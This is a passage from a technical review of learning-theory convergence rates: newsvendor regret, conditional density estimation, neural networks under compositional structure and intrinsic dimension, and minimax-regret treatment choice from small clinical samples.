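The worst case in the last row is a café where demand is either 0 or 100, depending on whether a school trip arrives. The café should order 100 sandwiches if the probability of a trip is above 25% and none if it is below. This is a decision with one threshold, so regret falls slowly as data grows if the probability is close to 25% on many days. Besbes and colleagues prove that the worst distributions for the newsvendor always have this all-or-nothing form.

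Their main result is that general bounds greatly overstate how much data the newsvendor needs. They computed the worst-case regret exactly, for past days whose cumulative probabilities are all within 0.02 of the new day's. Choosing the order quantity that minimises the cost over 5 past days halves the worst-case regret compared with having no data, while the best earlier bound required 24,461 days to guarantee this. With 16 days the regret falls to a quarter, which the earlier bound could not guarantee with any number of days. Adding more days eventually makes the worst-case regret rise again, so they propose using only some of them.

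The time it takes to collect such similar days depends on the number of features. Suppose the cumulative probabilities on two days differ by at most the largest difference in any feature. To be sure that a past day's probabilities are within 0.02 of the new day's, the café then needs all five features to be within 0.02. If days are evenly spread, about one in ten million qualifies, so collecting 16 takes about 160 million days.

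Even without features, a cautious café needs more data than one that cares only about its expected cost. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) shows that the worst-case regret falls like n^(−1/2) for expected cost, but only like n^(−1/4) for the average of the café's worst results, counting bad luck in both the sample and the day's demand. Halving the regret takes 4 times the data in the first case and 16 times in the second.

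Estimating a single quantile still has advantages, because the 75% quantile, for example, may follow a simple formula even if the rest of the distribution does not. *Quantile regression with deep ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that neural networks can estimate a single quantile at the best possible rate, including when that quantile is built from functions of fewer variables.

### What other losses give

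Efromovich's *Conditional Density Estimation in a Regression Setting* (2007) gives both the exponent and the constant in the best rate for squared error with one outcome and one feature. If the density has two derivatives in each direction, the integrated squared error falls like n^(−2/3). Its square root falls like n^(−1/3), which matches Tang and Yang's formula for the L1 error. For extremely smooth densities, including many built from normal distributions, the squared error falls like (log n)²/n, almost as fast as when estimating a single number. His estimator also converges faster automatically when the feature is irrelevant.

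The log loss behaves differently because it heavily penalizes errors about rare outcomes. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (Bilodeau, Foster and Roy, 2021) shows that for a fixed number of categories with bounded slopes, the worst-case excess log loss falls like n^(−1/(d_feat+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With five features this is n^(−1/6), so halving the excess takes 64 times the data. If every category's probability stayed well above zero, the rate would be n^(−2/7), and halving the excess would take about 11 times the data.

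Pinsker's inequality turns the log-loss rate of n^(−1/6) into an L1 guarantee of only n^(−1/12), which is slower than the n^(−1/7) that cell averaging achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues reach their log-loss rate by adding a little probability to every outcome, so that no forecast is zero, and then averaging many candidate functions, weighted by how well they fit the data.

### Choosing the widths, and recent estimators

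The best m and h depend on β and γ, which the café doesn't know. Li and colleagues hold out half of the data and use the other half to build estimates with many pairs of widths. For any two estimates, they find the set of outcomes to which the first gives a higher density than the second. They keep the estimate that best predicts how often the held-out outcomes fall in these sets. This estimate reaches the best rate without knowledge of β or γ.

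Bott and Kohler (2014), in *Adaptive estimation of a conditional density*, had already used a similar method and proved that its expected L1 error is at most five times that of the best widths, plus a term that shrinks with n. At n = 500 that term is above 20, and an L1 error can never exceed 2, so the guarantee is uninformative at that sample size. In their simulations with 500 cases, one feature and an exponentially distributed outcome, the best widths gave an average L1 error of 0.20. Their method gave 0.25 to 0.28, depending on how they split the data, and ordinary cross-validation gave 0.35.

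Several recent papers extend these results to neural networks. *Deep Bootstrap* (2026) proves that conditional diffusion models, which generate outcomes by gradually removing noise, reach the best L1 rate up to logarithmic factors. In *Deep Conditional Distribution Estimation via Nonparametric Exponential Tilt Models*, Lang, Liu and Qin (2026) forecast with a weighted list of past outcomes, using a neural network to set the weights from the features. They prove that means and quantiles computed from this list have the same error rate as the fitted network, assuming that the same outcomes are possible every day.

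The best evidence on real data comes from *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*. In it, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) tested TabPFN and TabICL on 39 datasets with 5 to 563 features. Both are neural networks trained in advance on many synthetic datasets and applied to new records without further training. Either TabPFN or TabICL had the best squared-error score on 32 of the 39 datasets with 50 training cases, on 36 of 39 with 1,000, and on 12 of the 16 datasets that had 20,000. At estimating the distances of galaxies, TabPFN with 50,000 galaxies did better than every rival with 500,000.

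At a rate as slow as n^(−1/7.5), ten times the data lowers the error by only 26%, so a method with a moderately better constant can offset a tenfold saving in data. The score only ranks the methods, so even the best-scoring method's forecasts could be far from the true densities.

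## Probabilities built from functions of few variables, and neural networks

Some neural networks forecast well from dozens or hundreds of features, although the rates for smooth functions suggest that no available amount of data could be enough. This is possibly because real probabilities are simpler than the bumpy functions used in the lower-bound proofs. A probability may depend on many features, but only through a series of steps that each combine a few numbers. The rate then depends on the number of variables in the largest step instead of the number of features.

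### Sums of one-variable functions

The simplest structure of this kind is a sum,

η(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

which statisticians call an additive model. Age contributes some amount to the risk of death, blood pressure contributes another, and neither amount depends on the other features.

Suppose a doctor has 20 evenly spread features and cuts each into 20 bands. Cell averaging would need 10^26 cells, while the additive model needs only a baseline and 19 numbers per feature, or 381 numbers. She can choose these by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. If the steepest slopes of the 20 functions add up to at most 1, the bias is at most 0.05. The average squared noise of a least-squares fit is about the variance of the outcome times the number of fitted numbers, divided by the number of patients n. The variance here is at most 1/4,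 so the noise is at most about √(381/(4n)), which is 0.05 with 38,000 patients. Cell averaging with the same bands needed 10^28 patients for the same guarantee.

To cut the error to a tenth, she needs ten times as many bands, and so ten times as many numbers to fit. She must also cut the squared noise by a factor of 100, so she needs 1,000 times as much data in total. The error falls like n^(−1/3), the rate for a single feature, however many features there are.

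The assumption is strong because it rules out any interaction between features. If low blood pressure doubles the risk at every age, it adds 2 percentage points for a patient whose risk is 2% and 20 points for one whose risk is 20%, so a function of age plus a function of blood pressure cannot describe the risk. The logarithm of the risk is such a sum, however, so the probability can be computed in two steps, by adding the functions and then taking the exponential of the result.

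### Chains of functions

Longer chains can describe more complicated interactions. Many quantities in medicine are functions of two others, such as body mass index (weight and height) and the shock index (pulse divided by systolic blood pressure). A doctor could combine the shock index with age into a score for the circulation, combine that score with another one, and continue until only the risk of death is left. With 20 features, this takes five rounds of pairing (20 numbers become 10, then 5, 3, 2 and 1) and 19 functions of two variables. If each variable is divided into 20 bands, a table of each function has 400 entries, so the 19 tables have 7,600 in total.

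Learning the chain is harder than learning 19 separate functions because the records contain only features and deaths, not the intermediate scores. The forecaster also may not know which features belong together.

In *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025) worked out how much this structure helps a user who guesses the outcome and so has a threshold of 50%. They assume that

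- η is the result of q + 1 steps, each of which turns a list of numbers into a new list of limited length;
- every number in a new list is either a function with smoothness β of at most d\* numbers from the previous list, or the largest of several of them;
- the margin condition holds with exponent α, which limits how many patients have probabilities close to the threshold.

The largest-number option suits images, for example, where a photograph shows a cat if any part of it does. Zhang and colleagues assume nothing about how the features are distributed. Under these conditions, the regret of the best method for the worst η falls like

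n^(−(1+α)b/((2+α)b + d\*)), where b = β × min(1, β)^q.

This is Audibert and Tsybakov's rate for features whose density may be close to zero, with d\* in place of d and b in place of β. When β is at least 1, b equals β, because each step magnifies earlier errors by at most a constant factor. When β is 1/2, a later step can behave like a square root, turning an error of 0.0001 into 0.01, and a second such step turns that into 0.1, so each extra step halves b.

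In the doctor's example, d = 20 and d\* = 2. With β = 1 and α = 0, the rate is n^(−1/4), whereas without the chain it would be n^(−1/22). Cutting the regret to a tenth takes 10^4 times the data instead of 10^22 times. It takes 10^5 times the data if the largest step has three variables, and 10^7 times if it has five. With α = 1 and two variables, it takes about 320 times the data.

No method can have a better rate. When β is at least 1, one reason is that the class includes functions of only two of the 20 features, and the argument with hidden bumps and dents applies to those two. Zhang and colleagues prove the lower bound for every β and α, provided that the limit on the size and steepness of the functions is not too small. The bound holds even if no step takes a maximum and the density of the features is bounded above. It is an open question whether a density that is also bounded below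 allows a faster rate, as it does without chains.

They also question a step in Audibert and Tsybakov's proof of the corresponding rate without chains. The step may fail if a positive share of patients have η exactly equal to 1/2. Their own theorem avoids this problem by counting such patients as close calls.

### Networks that reach the rate

A neural network is a chain of simple steps. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by adjustable weights, adds them up, subtracts a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network, this function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

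Zhang and colleagues prove that ReLU networks trained to minimise the hinge loss reach the best rate, up to logarithmic factors. With death coded as y = 1 and survival as y = −1, the hinge loss for an output f is max(0, 1 − yf). If a patient's probability of death is η, the expected loss for f between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2η − 1)f. This is 1 − 0.8f for a patient with η = 0.9 and 1 − 0.1f for one with η = 0.55. Both are smallest at f = 1, so the ideal network gives the same output for the two patients, which shows that death is the more likely outcome but not how likely it is.

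Like any rule fitted directly for one decision, such a network applies to only one threshold. Counting each death 11.5 times in training would move that threshold from 50% to 8%.

The bound replaces n with n/(log n)³, which is only 379 for a million cases. Starting from a million cases, cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 58,000 times as much data, compared with 10,000 times without the logarithms. The exponent does not depend on d, but the constant in front can grow with the number of features and the number of steps, and the theorem gives no value for it.

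Networks that minimise the log loss do give probabilities. In earlier work on yes-or-no events, Zhang and colleagues showed that the excess log loss of these networks falls like n^(−b/(b+d\*)), up to logarithms, and that no method has a better rate. For two-variable functions with β = 1, the rate is n^(−1/3). By Pinsker's inequality, the regret is then at most of order n^(−1/6), so cutting this bound tenfold takes 10^6 times as much data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these networks are worse for decisions because they use data to estimate the exact probabilities. But n^(−1/6) is only an upper bound that comes from converting log loss to regret, and the actual regret may fall faster.

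Least squares gives a better guarantee for probabilities. According to the review of earlier work in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* by Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), ReLU networks fitted by least squares reach the best rate in average squared error for chains of smooth functions, up to logarithmic factors. In the doctor's example that rate is n^(−1/2), so the L1 error falls like n^(−1/4). Users whose aims are unknown then have a guarantee with the same rate as the user with a threshold of 50%.

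### Several outcomes and small probabilities

Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, study networks that minimise the log loss with K possible outcomes. They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which needs a modification because a network can assign zero probability to an outcome that happens. Suppose the true risk of death is 50% for everyone, and there is one feature, evenly spread between 0 and 1. In a sample of 20 patients, the chance is 1 in 3.5 billion that each patient either has a feature in the lowest third and dies or has one in the highest third and survives. A flexible network fitted to that sample may forecast certain death in the lowest third and certain survival in the highest, which makes its divergence infinite. The expected divergence is then infinite too, because the sample has a nonzero chance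 of occurring.

They therefore cap the logarithm of the ratio of true to estimated probability at a number B. With a cap of 2, the capped divergence still limits the L1 distance, which is at most twice its square root. The expected capped divergence falls, up to logarithms, like

n^(−(1+ν)β/((1+ν)β + d)).

Here ν, between 0 and 1, measures how rare small probabilities are. For each outcome, the share of patients whose probability of that outcome is at most t must not exceed a constant times t^ν. Small probabilities matter because the divergence, like the log loss, heavily penalises errors about rare outcomes.

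With 20 features and β = 1, the rate is n^(−1/21) if ν = 0 and n^(−1/11) if ν = 1. Cutting the bound tenfold therefore takes 10^21 or 10^11 times the data, respectively, so these networks still suffer from the curse of dimensionality under smoothness alone. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber remark that a chain structure would bring similar improvements here, but they do not prove it. The bound also grows quickly with the number of outcomes. With 20 features and ν = 1, it is about 400 times larger for ten outcomes than for two.

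The condition on ν works in the opposite direction to the margin condition. If nearly every photograph clearly shows one kind of object, few probabilities are close to 1/2, which helps a user who guesses the label. But then most labels have probabilities near zero, which makes the log loss harder to reduce.

### Features near a low-dimensional surface

The distribution of the features can also make a problem easier, even if η has no simple structure. Suppose that 20 blood tests all depend on two underlying quantities, such as kidney function and inflammation. The patients then lie on a two-dimensional surface inside the 20-dimensional cube. If each test varies linearly with the two quantities, at most about 69,000 of the 10^26 cells can contain any patients. Halving the band width multiplies the number of occupied cells by about 4 instead of by a million. The dimension of the surface, m,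 is called the intrinsic dimension of the data.

Some methods benefit from the surface even if the forecaster doesn't know it exists. The distance from a new patient to the k nearest past patients shrinks like (k/n)^(1/m), whatever the number of features. Banerjee and Sarkar therefore fit a separate small network to the nearest neighbours of each new patient. For β up to 1, the squared error for that patient falls like n^(−2β/(2β+m)), up to logarithms, and no method has a better rate. They also give a rule for choosing k from the data that doesn't require β or m. Earlier theorems showed that a single network fitted to all the data can reach rates that depend on m, but several require the forecaster to choose the network based on m.

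Measurement error scatters real features, so at best they lie near a surface rather than on it. A scatter of about 0.01 in every feature hardly matters when the bands are 0.05 wide. Once the bands are narrower than 0.01, the patients spread over many more cells and all 20 features matter again. The faster rate therefore holds only until the error falls to a certain level.

### Evidence from images

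Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated m for widely used collections of images. In m dimensions, doubling the radius around a point captures about 2^m times as many neighbours, so the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours give an estimate of m. They checked the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator with 128 adjustable inputs. When they varied ten of the inputs and set the others to zero, the estimates settled around ten.

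The estimates for real images depend on the number of neighbours used in the calculation, which ranges from 3 to 20. The last column of the table shows how much the data must grow to halve the error when β = 1 and m is the only structure.

| Images | Numbers per image | Estimated m | Growth in n that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 7 to 13 | 512 to 33,000 times |
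| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 33,000 to 2.7 × 10^8 times |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 2.7 × 10^8 to 3.5 × 10^13 times |

The intrinsic dimension is thousands of times smaller than the number of pixel values in an ImageNet image, but it is still too large to explain why networks do so well. With ImageNet's n ≈ 1.3 million training images and m = 26, n^(−1/28) is 0.6. Yet the best networks in 2021 labelled 88.55% of its test images correctly.

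A margin condition may explain part of the difference. Most photographs clearly show one thing, so few probabilities are near 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the probabilities leave a gap around the threshold, the regret of hinge-loss networks under the chain assumption falls like (log n)/n, even with a network of fixed size. Success with images is therefore weak evidence about medical risks, which often lie well between 0 and 1.

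Pope and colleagues also tested directly whether intrinsic dimension affects the amount of data needed. They generated artificial images of two dog breeds, varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's inputs, then trained networks to tell the breeds apart and measured the error on 1,700 test images. The more inputs they varied, the more training images the network needed to reach a given error. When they varied 128 inputs and enlarged the images from 16 to 256 pixels on each side, the results hardly changed.

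Pope and colleagues could not control the dimension of real images. They took five random pairs of classes from each of four collections and resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels. Collections with a higher estimated dimension generally needed more data, but the order sometimes reversed in small samples, and the house-number images were closer in difficulty to CIFAR-10 than expected from their estimated dimensions. Pope and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is not the only property that matters.

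### How common chains are, and whether anyone can check

Zhang and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that many processes in physics, chemistry and biology seem to work at a series of increasing scales, and that at each scale things interact mainly with their neighbours. This is plausible for images, where edges form shapes and shapes form objects, but less obvious for 20 facts about a patient, which have no natural arrangement into neighbours.

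Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and prove that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently can be written as a chain of steps that each use only a few variables. The proof turns the computation into a circuit of logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the number of features.

This makes the structure almost universal but does not give a useful rate. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues treats the number of steps as fixed and requires a limit on how steep each step is. A circuit may have thousands of gates, and if each step can double an error, 50 steps in a row can multiply it by about 10^15.

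Danhofer and colleagues accept that a function with this structure may still be impossible to learn from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of polynomial size. The obstacle is computing time rather than the amount of data. There are about 2^24,000 circuits with 1,000 two-input gates and 100 inputs. If one of them determines the outcome exactly, 340,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that any circuit that fits all of them is right in at least 95% of new cases. But finding a circuit that fits may take far too long. Danhofer and colleagues point out that data on the intermediate steps would help a great deal. For example, a hospital could record whether each patient went into shock as well as whether the patient died.

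A forecaster with 20 features can compare an additive model, a chain of two-variable functions and an unrestricted method on cases she has set aside, to find which predicts best at her sample size. The result does not prove that η has the structure of the best method. An additive model may predict better than an unrestricted method even when η is not additive, because its estimates are much less noisy.

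The same caution applies to the real-data results in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026). The network first replaces the features with weighted sums of them. A penalty during training removes sums and features that contribute little, and the squared error then falls at a rate set by the number of sums that remain. Compared with other networks that select features, the method cut prediction error by 30.26% on data from a study of Alzheimer's disease and by 19.65% on data about comments on blog posts. These results are good evidence that the method is useful, but they compare it with other networks, not with the true probabilities.

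### Whether training finds the best network

Most theorems about networks describe the network of a given size that fits the data best. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the error into three parts: how far the best network of that size is from the truth, how much error the finite sample adds, and how far training falls short of the best fit. The classical rates set the third part to zero. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber include it as an explicit term, and their rate holds only if it is small enough. In practice nobody can measure it, because nobody knows the loss of the best-fitting network.

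Training can fail even when the probability is a chain of simple functions of two variables. The function u + v − 2uv is smooth, and for two yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0, it equals 1 when exactly one of them is present. Chained over 20 such features, it equals 1 when an odd number of them are present. Suppose patients die in exactly those cases, and each feature is present in half of the patients, independently of the rest. The death rate is then exactly 50% among patients with the same values for any 19 of the features, so a search that adds one feature at a time and keeps those that improve the forecasts keeps none.

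Some guarantees do include training. Jiao and colleagues describe results for networks made of many small networks in parallel, trained by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and pulls them back whenever they move outside a set limit. They list extending these results to other networks and improving their rates as open problems. However, according to Banerjee and Sarkar, Liang and colleagues showed in 2025 that the solutions ordinary gradient descent can settle on suffer from the curse of dimensionality.

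The networks in the theorems also differ from those used in practice, which often have more weights than cases. With a million cases, d\* = 2, β = 1 and α = 0, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives about 270 non-zero weights, up to a constant factor. Jiao and colleagues review an alternative theory that limits the size of the weights instead of their number, but it too assumes that training finds the best fit.

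### Errors for individual patients

A network with the best possible average error can still be badly wrong for some patients. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest error of a ReLU network fitted by least squares can fall as slowly as n^(−1/(d+1)). This happens even when the features are evenly spread, the noise is bounded, the true function is very smooth and the slopes of the fitted networks are bounded.

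With 20 features and β = 10, the average error of such a network can fall like n^(−1/4), the best possible rate, but its largest error falls no faster than n^(−1/21) in the worst case. Cutting the average error to a tenth then takes 10^4 times the data, and doing the same for the largest error takes at least 10^21 times. The best methods reduce both errors at almost the same rate.

The reason is that ReLU networks consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so a large error can occupy a very small region. If slopes are at most 1, an error of 0.1 can fall to zero within a distance of 0.1 in every feature. In 20 dimensions, such a region contains about one patient in 10^14, so it barely affects the average error or the fit to the data. It also barely affects the regret averaged over patients, which depends on the average error. But a small average error doesn't guarantee a small error for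 every patient.

The theorem covers numerical outcomes whose noise does not depend on the features, so it does not apply directly to deaths. Ding and colleagues show that networks with smooth units, including those that estimate probabilities by logistic regression, can avoid the problem, and that their largest error adapts to a chain structure. Smooth units have largely replaced ReLU in practice, including in large language models.

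Large local errors can occur even with a single feature. Banerjee and Sarkar simulated 1,000 cases from a curve that oscillates rapidly near zero and slowly elsewhere. A single ReLU network with 16 hidden units, fitted to all the data, smoothed away the rapid oscillations. Separate networks fitted to the five nearest neighbours of each point had a median squared error of 0.003 over 50 simulated datasets, compared with 0.023 for the single network.

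## Choosing a treatment from a small sample

A small average error over many patients does little to help a clinician who must treat one patient and has only ten records of patients like him. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski 2022) considers a patient who arrives at an emergency department bleeding and has immune thrombocytopenia, an autoimmune disease that lowers the platelet count. Aggressive treatment is better if the bleed is critical. Otherwise surveillance is better, because the treatment has side effects. The clinician does not know whether the bleed is critical, so she uses past records to estimate p, the probability that it is.

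To keep the problem simple, Manski assumes that aggressive treatment removes the danger completely, so that it has the same utility U for every patient. Surveillance has a utility of 1 if the bleed is not critical and 0 if it is, so its expected utility is 1 − p. Aggressive treatment is better when p is above 1 − U, which is the threshold, and

expected regret = |p − threshold| × probability of choosing wrongly.

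### Maximum regret over states

The clinician does not know p, so she judges a treatment rule by its maximum regret, which is its largest expected regret for any p that she thinks possible. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, had already used this criterion to choose treatments from the results of randomised trials.

Abraham Wald, who founded the theory of decisions based on samples, studied two other criteria. One averages expected utility over the possible values of p, using subjective weights, and Manski accepts it only when the clinician has a credible basis for the weights. The other, maximin, picks the rule whose worst expected utility is highest.

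Maximin leads to an absurd choice in this case. If p could be as high as 1, no rule can guarantee more than U, and treating everyone aggressively guarantees exactly U. A rule that sometimes chooses surveillance gets slightly less than U when p is just above the threshold. A clinician using maximin would therefore treat aggressively even after a thousand records without a critical bleed. Regret avoids this because it compares each choice with the best one available for the same p.

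With a threshold of 1/2 and no limits on p, the maximum regret is

- 1/2 for a clinician who always chooses the same treatment,
- 1/4 for one who tosses a coin,
- 1/16 for one who has a single record of a similar patient and treats aggressively if that patient's bleed was critical.

The last value is the peak of (p − 1/2)(1 − p), at p = 3/4.

But acting as if the estimate were true can also be worse than ignoring the data. If the threshold is 8%, always treating aggressively has a maximum regret of 0.08. Following a single record has a maximum regret of 0.21, because the clinician withholds treatment whenever that one patient was not ill. The maximum regret falls to 0.115 with two records and to 0.076 with three, which is lower than the 0.08 from ignoring the data.

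### The exact regret with N similar patients

Suppose that the threshold is 1/2 and that the clinician has records of N patients with the same features. The fraction who were ill has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N). If p is t standard deviations above 1/2, she chooses wrongly when the fraction falls at least t standard deviations below its mean. By the normal approximation,

expected regret = t × P(Z < −t) / (2√N),

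where Z is a standard normal variable. The product t × P(Z < −t) is largest at t = 0.75, where the probability of a wrong choice is 23% and the product is 0.17. Maximum regret is therefore about 0.085/√N. The average error of the estimated probability is about 0.40/√N when p is near 1/2, nearly five times as large.

The table compares these formulas with exact binomial calculations.

| | N = 10 | N = 100 |
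|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret, 0.085/√N | 0.027 | 0.0085 |
| Exact, if a coin toss settles ties | 0.027 | 0.0085 |
| Exact, if ties go to surveillance | 0.038 | 0.0096 |
| Average error of the estimate, 0.40/√N | 0.126 | 0.040 |
| Exact average error, at p = 1/2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |

With ten records, the estimate is typically off by 12 percentage points, but the worst expected loss is less than 3 points of utility. A 5–5 split is common at this sample size, so the handling of ties matters. Manski chooses surveillance when there is a tie, which raises the maximum regret by 40%.

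He also proves a general upper bound on maximum regret, but it is loose. For N = 100 and a threshold of 1/2, the bound is at best about 0.15, roughly fifteen times the exact value. He therefore recommends computing the exact value, which takes only a grid search over p.

The table also applies to comparisons of two treatments. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) studies a trial that gives each patient one of two treatments. Each success counts as a point for the treatment the patient received, and each failure counts as a point for the other treatment. The rule with the smallest maximum regret picks the treatment with more points and tosses a coin if they are tied. In the worst case, one treatment succeeds with probability a and the other with probability 1 − a. The loss from a wrong choice is then 2a − 1, so maximum regret is twice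 the value in the table.

Ten patients are no better than nine under this rule. Leaving out one patient at random never changes which treatment has the majority, and it breaks a 5–5 tie in favour of either treatment with equal probability, as a coin toss would. The exact maximum regret is 0.054 for nine or ten patients and just under 0.05 for eleven. Schlag (2006) likewise found in *ELEVEN* that limiting the error to 5% takes eleven tests. *A NOTE on MINIMAX REGRET RULES with MULTIPLE TREATMENTS in FINITE SAMPLES* extends the rule to more than two treatments.

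Mean regret can hide a lot of variation between samples. At N = 100 and p = 0.54, the clinician's regret is zero in most samples but 0.04 in about a fifth of them. For this reason, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, object to judging rules by mean regret alone. They minimise mean squared regret, which leads to giving the treatment to a fraction of patients. The fraction rises with the strength of the evidence, so a slight change in the data no longer switches everyone's treatment.

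### Significance tests and test-sample accuracy

A clinician might instead make surveillance the default, and treat aggressively only if she can reject the hypothesis that p is at most 1/2 at the 5% level. With ten records, this requires at least nine critical bleeds, since eight or more would occur 5.5% of the time at p = 1/2. If the true p is 0.77, she wrongly chooses surveillance 71% of the time, and her expected regret is 0.19. This is seven times the maximum regret of following the majority of the ten records, and three times the maximum regret of following a single record.

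Manski objects that the test limits the probability of one kind of error to 5%, however harmful that error is, and sets no limit on the other. If unnecessary treatment is worse than delayed treatment, that isn't a reason to use the test, because the utilities should already include the difference and would then raise the threshold above 1/2.

He also objects to judging a prediction method by its accuracy on a test sample, a set of cases held back from fitting, as the statistician Leo Breiman did. Manski says this accuracy describes one training sample and one test sample, whereas Wald's theory averages over all the samples that could have occurred, for every possible truth. Accuracy also doesn't measure what patients gain or lose when a clinician acts on the predictions.

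Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, go further and conclude that such out-of-sample (OOS) tests "cannot yield generalizable lessons". This is too strong when the test cases are a random sample of the patients the clinician will treat, because the test then gives an unbiased estimate of how often the fitted rule will be right, with a known margin of error. The clinician can also score the rule by utility instead of accuracy. The objection is much more convincing when the test cases come from another hospital or period, or when there are only a few.

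### Ten features and 1,024 groups

Ten yes-or-no features divide 10,000 patients into 2^10 = 1,024 groups of about ten. If the groups are equally common and the clinician uses only the records in the patient's own group, with a threshold of 1/2 and a coin toss for ties, the worst-case regret averages about 0.028. Her probability estimates are poor, but her decisions may still be much better than giving everyone the same treatment. If p is 70% in half of the groups and 30% in the others, giving everyone the same treatment has an average regret of 0.1, compared with about 0.02 for choosing each group's treatment from its own ten records.

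With fifteen features there are 32,768 groups, and about three quarters of them contain no patients. The average worst-case regret rises to 0.20, close to the 0.25 from choosing each patient's treatment by coin toss.

If the clinician assumes nothing about how the groups are related, the rule with the smallest maximum regret chooses each group's treatment using only that group's records. *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) proves this, and also proves that the rule ends up using no data at all as the number of groups grows. If a feature is continuous, maximum regret stays the same however many records there are, for the same reason that no estimate works for a probability that can change arbitrarily fast with the features.

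### When to pool unlike patients

A clinician usually knows something about how the groups are related. She may be confident, for example, that women's and men's risks differ by at most 10 percentage points when their other features are the same. Manski calls this a bounded-variation assumption. Under it, men's records provide information about women even if every recorded patient is a man. With a threshold of 1/2, choosing a woman's treatment from a single man's record has a maximum regret of 0.09, compared with 0.0625 for a single woman's record and 0.25 for a coin toss.

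When she has records of both men and women, she can give the men's records less weight. Manski computed the maximum regret for a woman whose risk is known to be between 20% and 60%, with a threshold of 40%.

| Women recorded | Men recorded | Women's records only | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
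| 30 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.016 |

Partial pooling is best in every row. With ten women and ten men, the best weights count each woman about three times as much as each man. Adding twenty more men lowers the maximum regret if the clinician adjusts the weights, but raises it if all records count equally, because the estimate then moves towards the men's risk.

She could also choose the weights by testing them on held-back cases, but Dominitz and Manski warn that this could nearly double the maximum regret. That figure comes from comparing the best weights with the worst ones in the table, so it is a limit on the possible damage, not a result from trying the method.

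The bound on the difference in risk also determines how much to pool among the 1,024 groups. Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and the clinician merges two groups of ten patients with equal weight. By the normal approximation, merging reduces her maximum regret if the two risks differ by at most about 6 percentage points, and may increase it if they differ by more.

She can also merge a group with the ten groups that differ from it in exactly one feature, which gives about 107 patients. If changing one feature changes the risk by at most 2 percentage points, merging lowers her maximum regret from 0.027 to 0.013. If the limit is 5 points, her maximum regret falls only to 0.023, and at 6 points merging doesn't reduce it.

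Manski argues that estimation with such bounds is "not systematically subject to the curse of dimensionality", because adding features may tighten some of the bounds. Two patients who are alike in more ways may indeed have more similar risks, but the clinician has to know enough about the disease to justify the tighter bounds. With twenty yes-or-no features, 10,000 patients occupy at most 1% of about a million groups. To collect at least 100 patients, she has to include people who differ from the patient she is treating in up to five features, and in 4.6 on average. To keep the bias as small as it was with ten features, the bound for each feature would have to be about five times as tight.

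Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, also bounds how much the groups can differ instead of assuming they are unrelated. He calls the result without such a bound "pathological".

Public statistics can also link the risks of different groups. Suppose that 70% of patients belong to group A and 30% to group B, and that half of all patients are ill. The risk in group A then determines the risk in group B exactly, since their weighted average must be 50%. For a threshold of 1/2, Manski finds that the maximum regret for a patient in group A is 0.011 with ten records from each group, whereas it would be 0.038 with only the ten records from group A.

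None of this helps with patients whom the records miss entirely, such as people who never volunteer for trials. If they make up a tenth of the target population, they could shift the average difference between the treatments by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the data cannot show which. In Stoye's comparison of two treatments, maximum regret therefore never falls below 0.05. By his formula, it reaches 0.05 at about 127 patients, and more records do not reduce it further.

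### Searching directly for a simple rule

Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov adapt empirical risk minimisation to treatment choice by looking for the simple rule with the highest welfare in past data instead of the fewest mistakes. They call this empirical welfare maximisation. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, explains how it works with data from a randomised trial:

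1. Choose a class of rules, for example "treat if a weighted sum of the features is above a cutoff".
2. For each rule, find the patients whose actual treatment was the one that the rule prescribes.
3. Add up their outcomes, dividing each by the probability of receiving that treatment, to make up for similar patients who received the other one.
4. Choose the rule with the highest total.

As with empirical risk minimisation, regret is at most twice the largest gap between a rule's measured and true performance. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that the expected regret is at most

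C × (M/κ) × √(v/n),

where C is a constant, M is the range of possible outcomes, κ is the smallest probability with which the trial assigned either treatment, and v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of patients that the rules can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. No method has a better rate.

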